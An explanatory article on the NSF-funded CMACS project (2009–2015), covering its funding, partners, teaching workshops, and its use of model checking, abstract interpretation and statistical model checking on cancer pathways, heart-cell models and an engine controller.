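# CMACS: the 2009 National Science Foundation Expedition on model checking and complex systems

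## The award, the team and the two methods

CMACS (Computational Modeling and Analysis of Complex Systems) was a research project on automatically checking how complicated systems behave. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) gave it $10 million over five years, starting in September 2009. Edmund Clarke, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, led the project. The award's formal title was "Next-Generation Model Checking and Abstract Interpretation with a Focus on Embedded Control and ...". Engineers already used both methods to find errors in computer chips and software. Model checking examines every state that a design can reach, while abstract interpretation analyses a program through a simplified approximation of it. Clarke's team wanted to extend both to systems that change continuously and partly by chance, such as a beating heart or the brakes of a car.

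### The money and the partners

CMACS received the maximum award from Expeditions in Computing, a programme that the NSF began in 2008 to give teams up to $2 million a year for five years. The award abstract, reproduced in Stony Brook University's *Next-Generation Model Checking and Abstract Interpretation*, credits the funding to the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act of 2009, the stimulus package that Congress passed during the recession. The abstract cites better treatments for disease and safer aircraft as reasons for the funding. It also lists the test problems that were to drive the research: how pancreatic cancer begins and progresses, when atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) sets in, and how control systems in cars and aircraft behave while they are still being designed.

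The NSF paid the money out as several linked grants. In *Model Based Analysis*, Cleaveland counted four lead universities which, judging by the grant records, were Carnegie Mellon, New York University, Stony Brook and Maryland. No single public list gives all the shares, but most can be pieced together from sources such as ProPublica's *Grant* (2012), which comes from a tracker of stimulus spending, and Grantome, a database of research grants. The University of Maryland announced its share in August 2009 in *Cleaveland, Marcus part of $10 million NSF collaborative research grant*. Cornell's figure comes from the CV of Fenton, a physicist who studies the heart.

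| Recipient | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon, including the two sub-awards below | $3,845,723 | ProPublica |
| – California Institute of Technology, which runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory | $462,458 | ProPublica |
| – University of Pittsburgh | $250,330 | ProPublica |
| Stony Brook | $1,858,340 | Stony Brook University |
| New York University | $1,848,082 | Grantome |
| Maryland | about $1.8 million | University of Maryland |
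| Cornell | $437,872 | Fenton |

Cornell's money is probably part of Stony Brook's, since Fenton's CV lists it under Stony Brook's award number. If so, the four main grants add up to about $9.35 million. Lehman College, part of the City University of New York, held a fifth grant, and most of the remaining $650,000 or so presumably went there. Stony Brook's grant ran from 1 September 2009 to 31 August 2015, and New York University's ended a year earlier, after five years.

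The sources disagree on the number of partners. The abstract lists seven institutions: Carnegie Mellon, the City University of New York, New York University, Stony Brook, Maryland, Cornell and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). The press release gives the number as eight. The eighth is most likely the University of Pittsburgh, which is missing from the abstract but appears in ProPublica's record as both a collaborator and a recipient of money. Another candidate is TGen, a genomics institute in Arizona, because hammersmith (2009) relayed news of the award under the headline *TGen joins NSF initiative to develop computational modeling tools*. However, ProPublica lists no payment to TGen under Carnegie Mellon's grant. It is unclear why the abstract omits Pittsburgh. The reason cannot be that Pittsburgh was a sub-recipient, since JPL was one too and is listed.

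JPL joined in May 2011, twenty months into the project. Export-control rules, which restrict sharing sensitive technology with foreigners, and the conditions on stimulus money had delayed its entry.

### Who did what

The abstract mentions two winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Clarke shared the 2007 award with E. Allen Emerson and Joseph Sifakis for developing model checking. Amir Pnueli of New York University, who had won in 1996, was the project's deputy director, according to his obituary in Dr. Dobb's, *NYU Computer Science Professor Amir Pnueli, 68*. He died of a brain hemorrhage on 2 November 2009, two months after the grants began, and it is unclear who replaced him. New York University still had Patrick Cousot, who had founded abstract interpretation with Radhia Cousot in the 1970s, so with Clarke and Cousot the project kept a founder of each of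 its two methods.

Fenton led the Cornell group and coordinated the work on atrial fibrillation. By about 2013, when Clarke gave the overview *Computational Modeling and Analysis for Complex Systems (CMACS)*, Fenton had moved to Georgia Tech, and the heart group also included computer scientists from Stony Brook, Carnegie Mellon and New York University. On pancreatic cancer, Clarke's own group worked with James Faeder's systems biologists and the cancer institute at Pittsburgh, and with Tongtong Wu, a biostatistician at Maryland. The work on control systems was not as clearly centred on one group. At Maryland, Rance Cleaveland studied embedded software, the programs inside devices such as antilock brakes and flight controls, while Steve Marcus was to build mathematical models of the uncertainty in both the control systems and the biology. JPL and Carnegie Mellon did their own work on vehicles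 and robots.

### The workshops at Lehman College

Part of the money paid for teaching. The proposal included plans for a yearly workshop for undergraduates, aimed at minority students, in the break between semesters. Lehman College, in the Bronx, held one each January from 2010 to 2014, according to *An Undergraduate Research Experience Studying Ras and Ras Mutants*, an article on one of the student projects. (Ras is a family of proteins whose mutations are found in many cancers.) The workshop subjects matched the project's biological test problems. Lehman College (2013) lists cell signalling for 2010 and 2012 and atrial fibrillation for 2011 and 2013.

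Nancy Griffeth, a professor at Lehman, organised the workshops. Four researchers from other institutions, including Faeder and Fenton, set the research projects, according to Lehman College's *NSF-CMACS Workshops on Computational Biology*. Each workshop lasted three weeks and began with lectures. In 2013, these included a demonstration by Fenton of the effect of electrical stimulation on the students' own hands. The students spent the third week on projects and presented their results at the end of it. In 2011, 15 undergraduates from the City University of New York studied how the voltage of heart cells behaves and when it becomes irregular. They co-authored *Teaching cardiac electrophysiology modeling to undergraduate students* (2011) with Clarke, Fenton and Griffeth.

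Clarke put total attendance at 66, or about 16 students a year over the first four workshops, and said that several had gone on to PhD programmes. That is encouraging but hard to assess, since nobody knows how many would have done so anyway.

### Model checking and temporal logic

Clarke and Emerson in the United States and Queille and Sifakis in France independently invented model checking in the early 1980s, as Clarke recounts in *Model Checking Overview*. A model checker is a program that takes a model of a system and a property the system should have. The model is a graph of states, with arrows for the possible steps between them. The program determines whether the property holds along every path from the initial state. If it does not, the program returns a counterexample, which is a path that violates the property.

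A pedestrian crossing, for example, can be described with three yes-or-no variables: whether the cars have a green light, whether someone has pressed the button, and whether the walk sign is on. At the start, the cars have green and the other two variables are "no". Pressing the button changes the second variable to "yes". The controller then turns the cars' light red. Next it turns on the walk sign and resets the button variable to "no", and finally it turns off the sign and gives the cars green again. It ignores any press made while the cars have red.

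Three yes-or-no variables allow 2³ = 8 combinations. The model checker starts from the initial state, adds every state one step away, then every state one step from those, and continues until it finds no new states. Here it reaches four states in total. No run can leave these four states, and the cars never have green while the walk sign is on in any of them, so the crossing is safe on every run, however long. This is stronger evidence than a tester would get by watching the crossing for a week.

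Now suppose a programmer splits the last step in two, so that the cars get a green light a moment before the walk sign turns off. The search then reaches a fifth state, with both signals on, and the checker prints the route to it: start, button, red light, walk sign, both signals on. Engineers like the method largely because such a counterexample shows them where to look for the mistake.

The property has to be written in a language that a computer can handle, and temporal logic serves this purpose. It is a formal language for statements about how things change over time, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Pnueli's 1977 paper "The Temporal Logic of Programs" brought it into computer science. Philosophers had temporal logics in the 1950s, so Pnueli's citation from the National Academy of Engineering, which Harel and Vardi (2012) reprint in *Amir Pnueli*, gives him too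 much credit by saying he invented it. New York University's *NYU Professor Amir Pnueli, 68, Distinguished Computer Scientist* more accurately says that he introduced it to computer science.

The operators have exact definitions. Take a run of the system, that is, a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on.

- "a until b" holds on the run if b is true at some state sₖ and a is true at every state before sₖ.
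- "Eventually b" is the special case in which a places no condition at all, so that b only has to become true at some point.
- "Always a" holds if "eventually not a" fails.

Safety at the crossing is then written as "always not (cars green and walk sign on)". Another kind of property is "always, if someone has pressed the button, then eventually the walk sign is on". If the controller can delay stopping the cars indefinitely, the counterexample is a loop in which the button stays pressed and the cars keep their green light forever. Some versions of the logic also put deadlines on the operators, as in "eventually within 20 minutes". For a medical device or a brake, the deadline can be the most important requirement.

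The difficulty with model checking is the number of states. A system with n yes-or-no variables has 2ⁿ possible combinations, so each extra variable doubles the number. Twenty variables give about a million states, and a hundred give more than 10³⁰, too many for any computer to visit one at a time. A single 32-bit number in a program counts as 32 variables. Researchers call this the state explosion problem, and Clarke, in his talk *Model Checking*, described a career of work on it as a "27 year quest". He also used the Intel Pentium's 1994 division bug to show why this work matters. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727, multiplying the result by 3,145,727 and subtracting that from 4,195,835 should give zero, but the faulty chip gave 256.

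### Abstract interpretation

Abstract interpretation avoids the explosion by not examining states individually. Cousot describes it as a theory of sound approximation. An approximation is sound if it covers everything the program can do, so if the analysis finds no error, the program has none of the kind the analysis looks for. The drawback is that the approximation may also cover things the program cannot do.

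A short program shows both sides of the bargain. It counts upwards from zero in steps of two, and divides by i − 5 on each pass:

```
i = 0
while i < 10:
    y = 100 / (i - 5)
    i = i + 2
```

The analysis tracks an interval for i, from its lowest to its highest possible value, instead of its exact value. At the top of the loop the interval starts as [0, 0]. One pass adds 2 and gives [2, 2], and the smallest interval that covers both is [0, 2]. Another pass gives [0, 4]. If the limit were a billion instead of ten, continuing this way would take half a billion passes. The analysis therefore extrapolates from the rising upper end and replaces it with infinity. This deliberate overestimate is called widening.

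From [0, ∞) the analysis can recover some precision. The loop body runs only when i is below 10, so the interval there shrinks to [0, 9]. Adding 2 gives [2, 11], and including the starting value makes the interval [0, 11] at the top of the loop. Another pass changes nothing, so the analysis stops. It has shown, without running the program, that i never exceeds 11 and is 10 or 11 when the loop ends. This result is correct but slightly imprecise, since the true final value is 10.

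The analysis does, however, warn of a possible division by zero. Inside the loop i lies in [0, 9], so i − 5 lies between −5 and 4, a range that includes zero. The warning is a false alarm, because the real program reaches the division only when i is 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. The analysis raises it because an interval cannot express that i is even. A second approximation, which tracks only whether a number is odd or even, would remove the warning. Since i is always even, i − 5 is always odd and cannot be zero. Much of the skill is in choosing approximations that are precise enough to avoid such alarms but simple enough to compute for a large program.

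The benefit is that the method can analyze very large programs. The University of Maryland's announcement gives the example of the Airbus A380, whose primary flight control program has a million lines of code, far too many for a state-by-state search.

### From chips to cells

Each method is strong where the other is weak, and the team planned to integrate them tightly in "MCAI 2.0", short for model checking and abstract interpretation. Maryland's announcement doesn't explain how, but the loop above shows what combining them could offer. Abstract interpretation would quickly check the whole program and flag one suspicious line. A model checker could then search the few states that matter to that line, find that i is never 5, and dismiss the alarm. Abstraction can also shrink a system that is too big for model checking until an exhaustive search becomes possible. Researchers had combined the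 two methods in similar ways before 2009, but the team's plan was ambitious in the kind of system it wanted to apply them to.

Most of the test problems involve hybrid systems, which are models that combine continuous change, given by differential equations, with sudden switches between modes. A thermostat is the standard simple example. When the heater is off, the temperature T of a room drifts towards the outside temperature Tₒ according to dT/dt = −k(T − Tₒ), where k measures how fast the room loses heat. When the heater is on, the right-hand side has an added constant h for the incoming heat. The thermostat switches the heater on when T falls to 18 degrees and off when T reaches 22.

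The system has only two modes, but the temperature can be any real number within a range, so there are infinitely many states and a search that visits them one by one cannot finish. Interval analysis also gets harder. Adding 2 to an interval is easy, but following an interval of temperatures through a differential equation usually means computing bounds that are somewhat too wide, and the excess can grow at every step. If the outside temperature varies at random, it may be impossible to guarantee that the room always stays above 17 degrees, so it is more useful to ask how likely that is.

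Clarke thought that living things and embedded computers raise these same difficulties, which was the main reason for putting cancer and car brakes into one project. The overview slides list features that both kinds of system can have in any combination: they can mix continuous and discrete behaviour, involve chance, have a very large number of variables, respond out of proportion to their inputs, spread out over space, and react strongly to small disturbances. Errors in either can also cost lives. An aircraft's motion follows differential equations while its software switches between modes. The voltage across a heart cell also follows differential equations, and the cell's behaviour changes abruptly when the voltage crosses a threshold. A verification tool can treat both as the same sort of object, so Clarke expected a technique that worked in one field to transfer to the other.

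This is convincing as a point about mathematics but less so as a point about evidence. An engineer who checks a flight controller has the actual program, because people wrote it. A biologist's model of a tumour cell is a hypothesis, often with reaction rates that nobody has measured, and even a perfect proof about the model applies to the cell only as far as the model is right. This problem affected the cancer work much more than the work on vehicles.

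### What counts as CMACS work

Readers can easily credit the project with too much, because its members held other grants at the same time and their papers often thank several sponsors. Fenton's CV, for instance, lists a separate NSF grant of $170,000 for forecasting the electrical behaviour of the heart, which ran from 2012 to 2015 and so overlapped with CMACS for at least two years. Either grant, or both, may have funded a heart paper from that period.

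A result counts as CMACS work if the paper cites one of the project's award numbers or if the result is claimed in a project document, such as Clarke's overview. The paper's own acknowledgement is the safest guide. Smolka (2018), in *CMACS*, a poster entry from a later meeting of Expeditions teams, gives four award numbers: 0926166 for New York University, 0926190 for Stony Brook, and 0926181 and 0926194, which must belong to Carnegie Mellon and Maryland. Lehman College's was 0926200. The involvement of a CMACS researcher or a talk at a CMACS meeting is not enough. For example, at the project's review in October 2010, Krogh (2010), in *New Automotive Project with Toyota*, presented work on verifying car control systems that looks just like the CMACS test problem. That work belonged to a different project with its own three-year NSF grant, and the talk listed "Opportunities for CMACS" as a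 separate item.

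## Checking models of cancer by repeated simulation

Clarke's group studied pancreatic cancer by modelling signalling pathways, the chains of reactions that carry a signal from a cell's surface to its nucleus. Some steps involve only a few molecules, so chance affects what the cell does. In *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking with Application to Stateflow/Simulink Verification*, Zuliani, Platzer and Clarke (2013) put one of the group's cancer models at around 10⁴⁰ states, while methods that calculate the probabilities numerically can handle about 10⁸ at most. For models like this, the group used statistical model checking instead of exhaustive search. A computer runs many random simulations, checks whether each one satisfies a given property, and infers from the results whether the property is probable enough.

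### The HMGB1 model

HMGB1 is a protein that dying cells release, and many tumours contain too much of it. Experiments on pancreatic cancer cells had shown that blocking HMGB1 and its receptor makes more cells die. Gong, Zuliani and colleagues built what they believed was the first computational model of HMGB1's role in tumour growth (*Analysis and verification of the HMGB1 signaling pathway*, 2010). The model has 31 kinds of molecule and 59 reactions. The signal starts at the receptor and spreads through three connected pathways. One controls p53, a protein that can stop a cell from dividing or make it kill itself. The other two control cyclins D and E, which push the cell towards division.

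The team simulated the model with Gillespie's algorithm, a standard method for chemistry with small numbers of molecules. At each step, the program calculates the rate of every reaction from the molecules present. It then draws a random waiting time until the next reaction, picks the reaction at random, with faster ones more likely, and updates the molecule counts. Because of these random choices, two runs from the same starting point differ.

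The team also solved the model as ordinary differential equations, which leave out chance. In the random simulations, the levels of p53 and its inhibitor MDM2 were still oscillating after 10 hours, but in the differential equations the oscillations had largely died away by then. Experiments on irradiated breast cancer cells had found oscillations lasting more than 72 hours, so the random version was closer to real cells, at least with the reaction rates the team chose.

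Each property is a temporal logic formula with time limits. One requires that more than half of the protein PI3K, an early link in the chain, becomes active within 20 minutes. The time limits make the check possible, because a run of 20 simulated minutes is always long enough to determine whether the property holds in that run. Nested limits add up, so to check that p53 drops below 33,000 molecules within 400 minutes and then stays there for 900, the program has to simulate 1,300 minutes.

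### When to stop simulating

Let p be the unknown probability that a run satisfies the property. The team wanted to know whether p is at least 0.9 (hypothesis H₀) or less (H₁). Running a fixed number of simulations would waste effort on easy cases, so their program reassesses the evidence after every run. It computes the Bayes factor B, the probability of the results so far if H₀ is true divided by their probability if H₁ is true. The program accepts H₀ when B exceeds a threshold T (1,000 in this study), rejects it when B falls below 1/T, and otherwise runs another simulation.

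To calculate B, one needs a prior, which is a distribution saying how plausible each value of p was before the first run. The method uses the Beta family of distributions, whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. After x successes in n runs,

B = (P(H₁) / P(H₀)) × (1/F(0.9) − 1)

where P(H₀) and P(H₁) are the prior probabilities of the hypotheses, and F(0.9) is the probability that a Beta distribution with parameters x + α and n − x + β assigns to values up to 0.9.

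Under the flat prior, α = β = 1, all values of p are equally plausible, so P(H₀) is 0.1, P(H₁) is 0.9 and the first term is 9. If the first 22 runs all succeed, F(0.9) is 0.9²³, or about 0.0886, and B is 9 × (1/0.0886 − 1), or about 92.5. This favours H₀ but is far below 1,000, which B first passes after 44 straight successes.

The results for PI3K depended on how much HMGB1 the simulation started with:

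| HMGB1 molecules | Successes / runs | Is p at least 0.9? | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 / 9 | Rejected | 6 seconds |
| 9,000 | 315 / 380 | Rejected | 285 seconds |
| 100,000 | 22 / 22 | Accepted | 16 seconds |

The middle case took so long because its success rate, 83%, is close to the threshold. A success is 1.08 times as likely at p = 0.9 as at p = 0.83, while a failure is 1.7 times as likely at 0.83 as at 0.9. Successes are about five times as common, so their combined effect nearly cancels that of the failures. A hundred runs with 83 successes shift the odds between these two values by a factor of only about 10, and shifting them by a factor of 1,000 takes about 300 runs.

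The table also shows the program stopping at 22 straight successes, half the number that a flat prior requires. Gong and colleagues do not state which prior they used. It cannot have been flat, because the program would then also have rejected H₀ after three straight failures, not nine. No single prior fits all their counts. For one property of p53, the program accepted after 22 successes and one failure, but for two other properties it continued to 37 successes and one failure. B depends only on these totals, so with the same prior those two tests would also have stopped at 23 runs. Perhaps the team changed the prior between properties, or perhaps one of the counts is a misprint. The verdicts are probably right either way, but readers cannot reproduce the stopping points from the article.

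A theorem shows that, for any prior, the probability of a wrong verdict averaged over that prior is at most 1/T, here one in a thousand. Even so, no test of this kind could reliably tell a p of 0.8999 from 0.9. Håkan Younes and Reid Simmons, who pioneered statistical model checking, dealt with this by choosing a small margin around the threshold within which either answer is acceptable. *Statistical Model Checking for Biological Applications* (2014), a review, traces the use of such methods on biological models back to 2006. Jha, Clarke and colleagues introduced the Bayesian version in *A Bayesian Approach to Model Checking Biological Systems* (2009). Their paper acknowledges earlier grants but none of the CMACS awards, so the project adopted an existing test.

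### How much a passed check proves

The HMGB1 study has the weakness of any model with unmeasured reaction rates. Gong and colleagues say they chose some of the rates to agree qualitatively with earlier experiments, and they then checked the model against findings from earlier experiments. Passing these checks shows that the model is consistent and that one set of rates can reproduce several known behaviours at once. It does not show that real cells work this way, since a different set of reactions with different rates might also pass. The error bound of one in a thousand covers only the sampling, not the choice of reactions and rates.

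The authors reply that the model can be compared with experiments only qualitatively but "still provides valuable information" about how the pathway responds to different stimuli, and that future experiments will allow more realistic models. That is fair if "information" means hypotheses to test, such as the model's prediction that p53 falls and cyclin E rises as the dose of HMGB1 increases, which a laboratory could measure. The authors also acknowledge that three pathways are far from the whole network. Gong, Zuliani and colleagues added a fourth, centred on the protein NFκB, in a 2012 follow-up, *Computational Modeling and Verification of Signaling Pathways in Cancer*.

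### Models without reaction rates

Another way to handle the unknown rates is to leave them out of the model. *Formal Analysis for Logical Models of Pancreatic Cancer* (Gong, Zuliani and colleagues, 2011), which acknowledges CMACS award 0926181, treats each of 61 components of a pancreatic cancer cell as either on or off. Under a typical rule, a protein is on at the next step if it or one of its activators is on now and all its inhibitors are off. All the components update at the same time.

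This gives 2⁶¹ states, or about 2 × 10¹⁸. A symbolic model checker handles this many by storing sets of states as compact logical formulas and finding the successors of an entire set in one operation. The checks took minutes on a laptop and covered every possible run. They showed that the model cell always ends up proliferating permanently, and that it does not always die. They also showed that NFκB oscillates whenever the growth factor TGFβ is on at the start, and the authors suggested testing this by experiment.

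However, proving a formula may reveal little about the model. The paper reports that the cell does not proliferate until cyclin D is on, and says that this agrees with the excess of cyclin D found in pancreatic tumours. But cyclin D was already on in the model's initial state. "Not a until b" is true if b is true at the start, so this formula would hold however the proteins were connected.

In *Analysis of intercellular signal transduction in the tumor microenvironment*, Gong (2013) scaled the approach up to two cancer cells and a stellate cell, a neighbouring cell type that tumours recruit to help them grow. The model has 96 components, most with three levels (inhibited, active and overexpressed), and about 1.6 × 10⁴⁴ states. Checking took tens of minutes. When the growth signals around one cancer cell start overexpressed, all three cells eventually proliferate on every path.

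Gong also used this model to check whether raising the tumour suppressor RB to its top level in one cancer cell always leads that cell and the stellate cell to die and stop proliferating. The checker found counterexamples for RB and for another suppressor, PTEN. Gong attributes this to other pathways, which can keep the cells alive when a treatment targets a single gene. In statistical model checking, a single path cannot serve as a counterexample in this way, because one failed run does not refute a claim that 90% of runs succeed.

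Gong also reports the opposite result, that RB works on some path, and takes this to explain why single-gene therapies sometimes succeed. That conclusion does not follow, because the formula only requires a path on which death follows whenever RB reaches the top level. A path on which RB never reaches that level satisfies the formula automatically, and the update rule for RB always allows such a path.

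Discrete models need no reaction rates, which avoids some guesswork, but they cannot show whether something happens within 20 minutes or 20 hours. They also assume that every reaction in the cell runs at the same pace, a simplification that Gong acknowledged and planned to drop.

### Tests of the predictions

Most of the evidence offered for these models comes from experiments that predate them. *Systems Biology of Cancer* (Korsunsky, McGovern and colleagues, 2014), a review by project members in New York, lists results from an on-off model of the HMGB1 pathway that match observations. In the model, for example, extra HMGB1 increases proliferation and reduces cell death, and NFκB oscillates, but other laboratories had already published both findings. No later experiment or clinical trial designed to test the pancreatic models' new predictions has been found. The treatment targets proposed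 in the 2010 paper were not new either, since drugs against AKT, RAS and the cyclins' partner enzymes already existed.

A Pittsburgh model of immune cells has done better. In *The duration of T cell stimulation is a critical determinant of cell fate*, Miskov-Zivanov, Faeder and colleagues (2013) built a logic circuit of the signals that turn an undecided T cell into either a helper cell, which drives an immune response, or a regulatory cell, which suppresses one. Immunologists had attributed the outcome to the strength of the signal. In the model, its duration mattered too, and a brief, high dose was best for producing regulatory cells. *Strength and Numbers*, a 2021 review of T cell tolerance, describes supporting experiments in which cutting the signal short produced more regulatory cells, both in cultures and in living animals. Sauer and colleagues had already reported this effect in 2008,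 so the model's success lies partly in explaining known results.

Bud Mishra's group at New York University modelled cancer at the level of the disease instead of the molecule. They represented its progression as a hybrid automaton, in which the modes are stages of the disease and drugs can block or slow the transitions between them. They wanted a computer to work out the order and timing of treatments. Such a model would need data from many single tumour cells, sampled from one patient at successive stages of an untreated cancer, but Korsunsky and colleagues point out that researchers could not yet routinely collect these samples. They saw connecting the pathway models to models of progression as future work.

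### The same test on an engine controller

The statistical method is easy to apply to machines, because it needs only a simulator and a property to check. Zuliani and colleagues applied it to a fuel controller for a petrol engine, an example that comes with Simulink, a design tool that car and defence companies use heavily. The controller aims for 14.6 parts of air to one part of fuel by mass. If one sensor fails, the controller supplies extra fuel to compensate, and if two or more fail at once, it shuts the engine down.

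The team added random one-second faults to three sensors. The property to check was that the fuel flow never stays at zero for a full second during the first 100 seconds. They tested whether its probability is at least 0.9 and whether it is at least 0.99, with T = 1,000 and, this time, a stated flat prior. They estimated the probability separately.

| Average seconds between faults, per sensor | Estimated probability | Runs to decide on 0.9 | Runs to decide on 0.99 |
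|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 7, 8 | 0.356 | 8 (rejected) | 2 (rejected) |
| 10, 8, 9 | 0.853 | 710 (rejected) | 8 (rejected) |
| 20, 10, 20 | 0.978 | 44 (accepted) | 1,626 (rejected) |
| 30, 30, 30 | 0.997 | 44 (accepted) | 239 (accepted) |

As with PI3K, the tests were longest when the true probability was just below the threshold. The 1,626 runs took 67 minutes on a desktop computer, and the statistics took about one second of that. A prior concentrated near the right answer cut the 710 runs to 255, but the team had got that answer from their own estimation program, which needed hundreds or thousands of runs. The estimation program was more clearly an advance. In the last case it needed 341 runs to estimate the probability to within 0.01, while an older method that fixed its sample size in advance needed 34,539.

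The sensors fail every few seconds, so this example demonstrates the method but does not assess a real engine. Real safety requirements concern much rarer failures, for which the flat prior is a problem. By the formula of Zuliani and colleagues, who consider this prior fine "for all practical purposes", about a thousand runs without a failure would be enough to accept that the probability of failure is below one in a billion. The flat prior spreads the alternative hypothesis over all higher failure rates, most of which a thousand runs without a failure would rule out. A system that fails once in a million runs would almost certainly pass the same test, although its failure rate is a thousand times too high.

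## Analysing heart cells and other continuous systems

A heart cell at rest has a voltage of about −85 millivolts across its membrane. When neighbouring cells pass it enough current, sodium ions rush in and raise the voltage to about 20 millivolts within a few milliseconds. Calcium flowing in then keeps the voltage up for a few hundred milliseconds while the muscle contracts, and potassium flowing out returns the voltage to its resting level. Physiologists call this cycle an action potential. When the cell is modelled as a hybrid system, the modes differ in which currents are switched on.

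The cycle travels through the heart as a wave. If a patch of cells cannot fire, the wave may curl around it into a spiral, which makes the heart beat too fast (tachycardia). If the spiral breaks up into many disordered spirals, the heart goes into fibrillation. The heart group therefore wanted to know when a cell loses its ability to fire.

### A heart cell in 26 pieces

In 2011, a team from Stony Brook, Cornell, New York University and the French institute INRIA turned this into a question that a computer could answer. Detailed models of a heart cell have 40 to 80 variables and 100 to 600 parameters, too many to analyse. Grosu, Batt and colleagues, in *From Cardiac Cells to Genetic Regulatory Networks*, started instead from a minimal model that Fenton had helped to develop, with four variables and 26 parameters. One variable is the voltage u, rescaled so that 0 means rest. The other three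 are gates, which open and close to control the inward currents. Three thresholds divide the voltage into four modes:

| Voltage | Behaviour of the cell |
|---|---|
| Lowest | Only the outward current flows. The voltage decays and the cell recovers. |
| Second | The voltage still decays, at a different rate. |
| Third | The slow inward (calcium-like) current starts. |
| Highest | The fast inward (sodium-like) current switches on and the cell fires. |

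In the lowest mode, the equation for the voltage is du/dt = e − g₁u, where e is the external stimulus and g₁ measures how easily current leaks out. The second mode has the same equation with g₂ in place of g₁. The equations for the upper modes are harder because they contain S-shaped curves, some of them as divisors. The team proved that one divided by such a curve is another S-shaped curve, so they could rewrite the model without the divisions. The rewritten model looked just like a model of genes switching each other on and off, and Batt had already co-developed a tool, Rovergene, for analysing such models.

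Rovergene works with straight lines, so the team replaced each curve with a chain of straight segments. An algorithm chose the breakpoints that gave the smallest error over all the curves in a mode at once. The four modes needed 2, 6, 4 and 14 segments, or 26 in total.

This approximation makes the analysis possible because each equation is now linear in each variable when the others are fixed. Rovergene divides the space of possible states into boxes. The rate of change at any point in a box is a weighted average of the rates at the box's corners, so only the corners need checking. For example, if the voltage is falling at every corner of one side of a box, it is falling everywhere on that side, and no run can cross it upwards. The condition at each corner is an inequality in the unknown parameters, and solving these inequalities gives the ranges.

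The team asked for parameters under which "always u is below the firing threshold" holds, for a stimulus of size 1 and any duration. Rovergene returned three conditions:

- g₁ is at least 166.9494 (the search went up to 180).
- g₂ is at least 7.6982 (the search went up to 10).
- 0.9688 g_out − 0.24784 g_in ≤ 26.0888, where g_out and g_in are the strengths of the outward and slow inward currents in the third mode.

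According to the team, each condition traps the voltage in a different mode, so any one of them is enough to stop the cell from firing. The first two are easy to check by hand. Under a constant stimulus of 1, the voltage u in the lowest mode levels off where g₁u = 1. For g₁ = 166.9494, u levels off at about 0.006, so the mode must end there. By the same reasoning, the second mode must end at about 0.13.

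The third condition almost certainly has its inequality sign the wrong way round. The outward current lowers the voltage, so it has to be strong to prevent firing. Dividing the condition by 26.0888 leaves exactly 1 on the right, which is the size of the stimulus. With the sign reversed, the condition therefore requires the outward current to at least balance the stimulus and the inward current combined.

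Grosu and colleagues believed this was the first automatic estimate of parameter ranges for heart cells. The demonstration works, although two of its three answers can be derived with a line of algebra. Its guarantee applies to the approximated cell, not to the original model, because the segments follow the original curves closely without enclosing them. The evidence that the approximation is good enough comes from simulations of a cable of 100 cells and a sheet of 800 × 800, in which both versions of the model produced similar action potentials and spiral waves. A test on real tissue that had lost its excitability, for example through lack of oxygen, was still in progress.

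A more serious limit is that Rovergene ignores time. It cannot check how long an action potential lasts or whether a spiral breaks up, so it cannot analyse fibrillation itself.

### Simulating a sheet of heart tissue

Simulation can show spirals breaking up, but it used to need a supercomputer. In one earlier study, simulating 0.6 seconds of heart activity took about ten hours on 6,144 processors. Bartocci, Grosu and colleagues moved the work to a graphics processor, which does the same calculation for many points at once, in *Toward Real-time Simulation of Cardiac Dynamics*. They ran five models on a single Nvidia card in a desktop computer. The table gives the computing time for one second of activity in a sheet of about 512 × 512 points, roughly the surface area of a human ventricle (one of the heart's lower chambers).

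| Model | Variables | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Karma | 2 | 0.97 seconds |
| Fenton's minimal model | 4 | 2 to 5 seconds |
| Beeler–Reuter | 8 | 11.3 seconds |
| Ten Tusscher–Panfilov | 19 | 35.4 seconds |
| Iyer–Mazhari–Winslow | 67 | 681 seconds |

With times rescaled to the same sheet size, the Beeler–Reuter simulation was about 11 times faster than another group's simulation of a nearly identical model. Much of the gain came from tailoring the code to each model, for instance by looking up values in the graphics card's fast memory instead of recalculating them.

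The times for the two largest models are misleadingly short because they come from single-precision arithmetic, which keeps about seven digits. Both models track the concentrations of ions inside the cell, which change so little in each step that the computer rounded some of the changes to zero. The errors accumulated, and after ten simulated minutes the spiral wave in the Ten Tusscher–Panfilov model was at a different point in its rotation. With double precision, the two models took about 70 and 1,300 seconds. "Near real time" is therefore accurate only for the small models. The sheets were also flat and had at most about 4 million points, while Bartocci and colleagues estimated that a whole human heart would need 17 to 134 million.

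This work does not appear to have produced a prediction of atrial fibrillation in any patient, although the award abstract from Stony Brook University listed predicting its onset among the project's test problems. Atrial fibrillation occurs in the upper chambers of the heart, but the 2011 analysis and the three largest simulation models dealt with cells from the ventricles, the lower chambers. A forecast for a patient would also require that patient's own parameters. Bartocci and colleagues mentioned patient-specific treatment only as something faster simulation might make possible.

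### Deciding formulas with a tolerance

Grosu's team replaced the curves because their tool could not handle them. Clarke's group at Carnegie Mellon kept the curves by asking a slightly easier question. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012) present the method in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, which lists CMACS award 0926181 among its sponsors.

To check a system this way, an engineer writes a formula whose solutions are sequences of states x₀, x₁, …, xₙ in which x₀ is a possible starting state, each later state can follow from the one before, and xₙ is unsafe. Any solution is a counterexample. If there is no solution, no run reaches an unsafe state in n steps.

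No algorithm can give the right answer for all such formulas once they may contain the sine function. Sine is zero at evenly spaced points, so a formula can use it to pick out the whole numbers, and no algorithm can decide which equations have whole-number solutions. *δ-Decidability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) showed that the problem remains undecidable when every variable is restricted to a bounded range, but becomes decidable if the user also accepts a small tolerance δ.

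The tolerance weakens each equation f = 0 to |f| ≤ δ. (Inequalities can first be rewritten as equations with an extra variable.) The solver then gives one of two answers:

- "unsat": the original formula has no solution.
- "δ-sat": the weakened formula has a solution.

Sometimes both answers are correct, and the solver may return either. For example, the equation x² + 0.0005 = 0 has no solution for x between −1 and 1, because the left side is never below 0.0005, so "unsat" is correct. With δ = 0.001, the weakened version is |x² + 0.0005| ≤ 0.001, which holds whenever x is within about 0.022 of zero, so "δ-sat" is also correct. With δ = 0.0001, the weakened version would have no solution either, and the solver would have to return "unsat".

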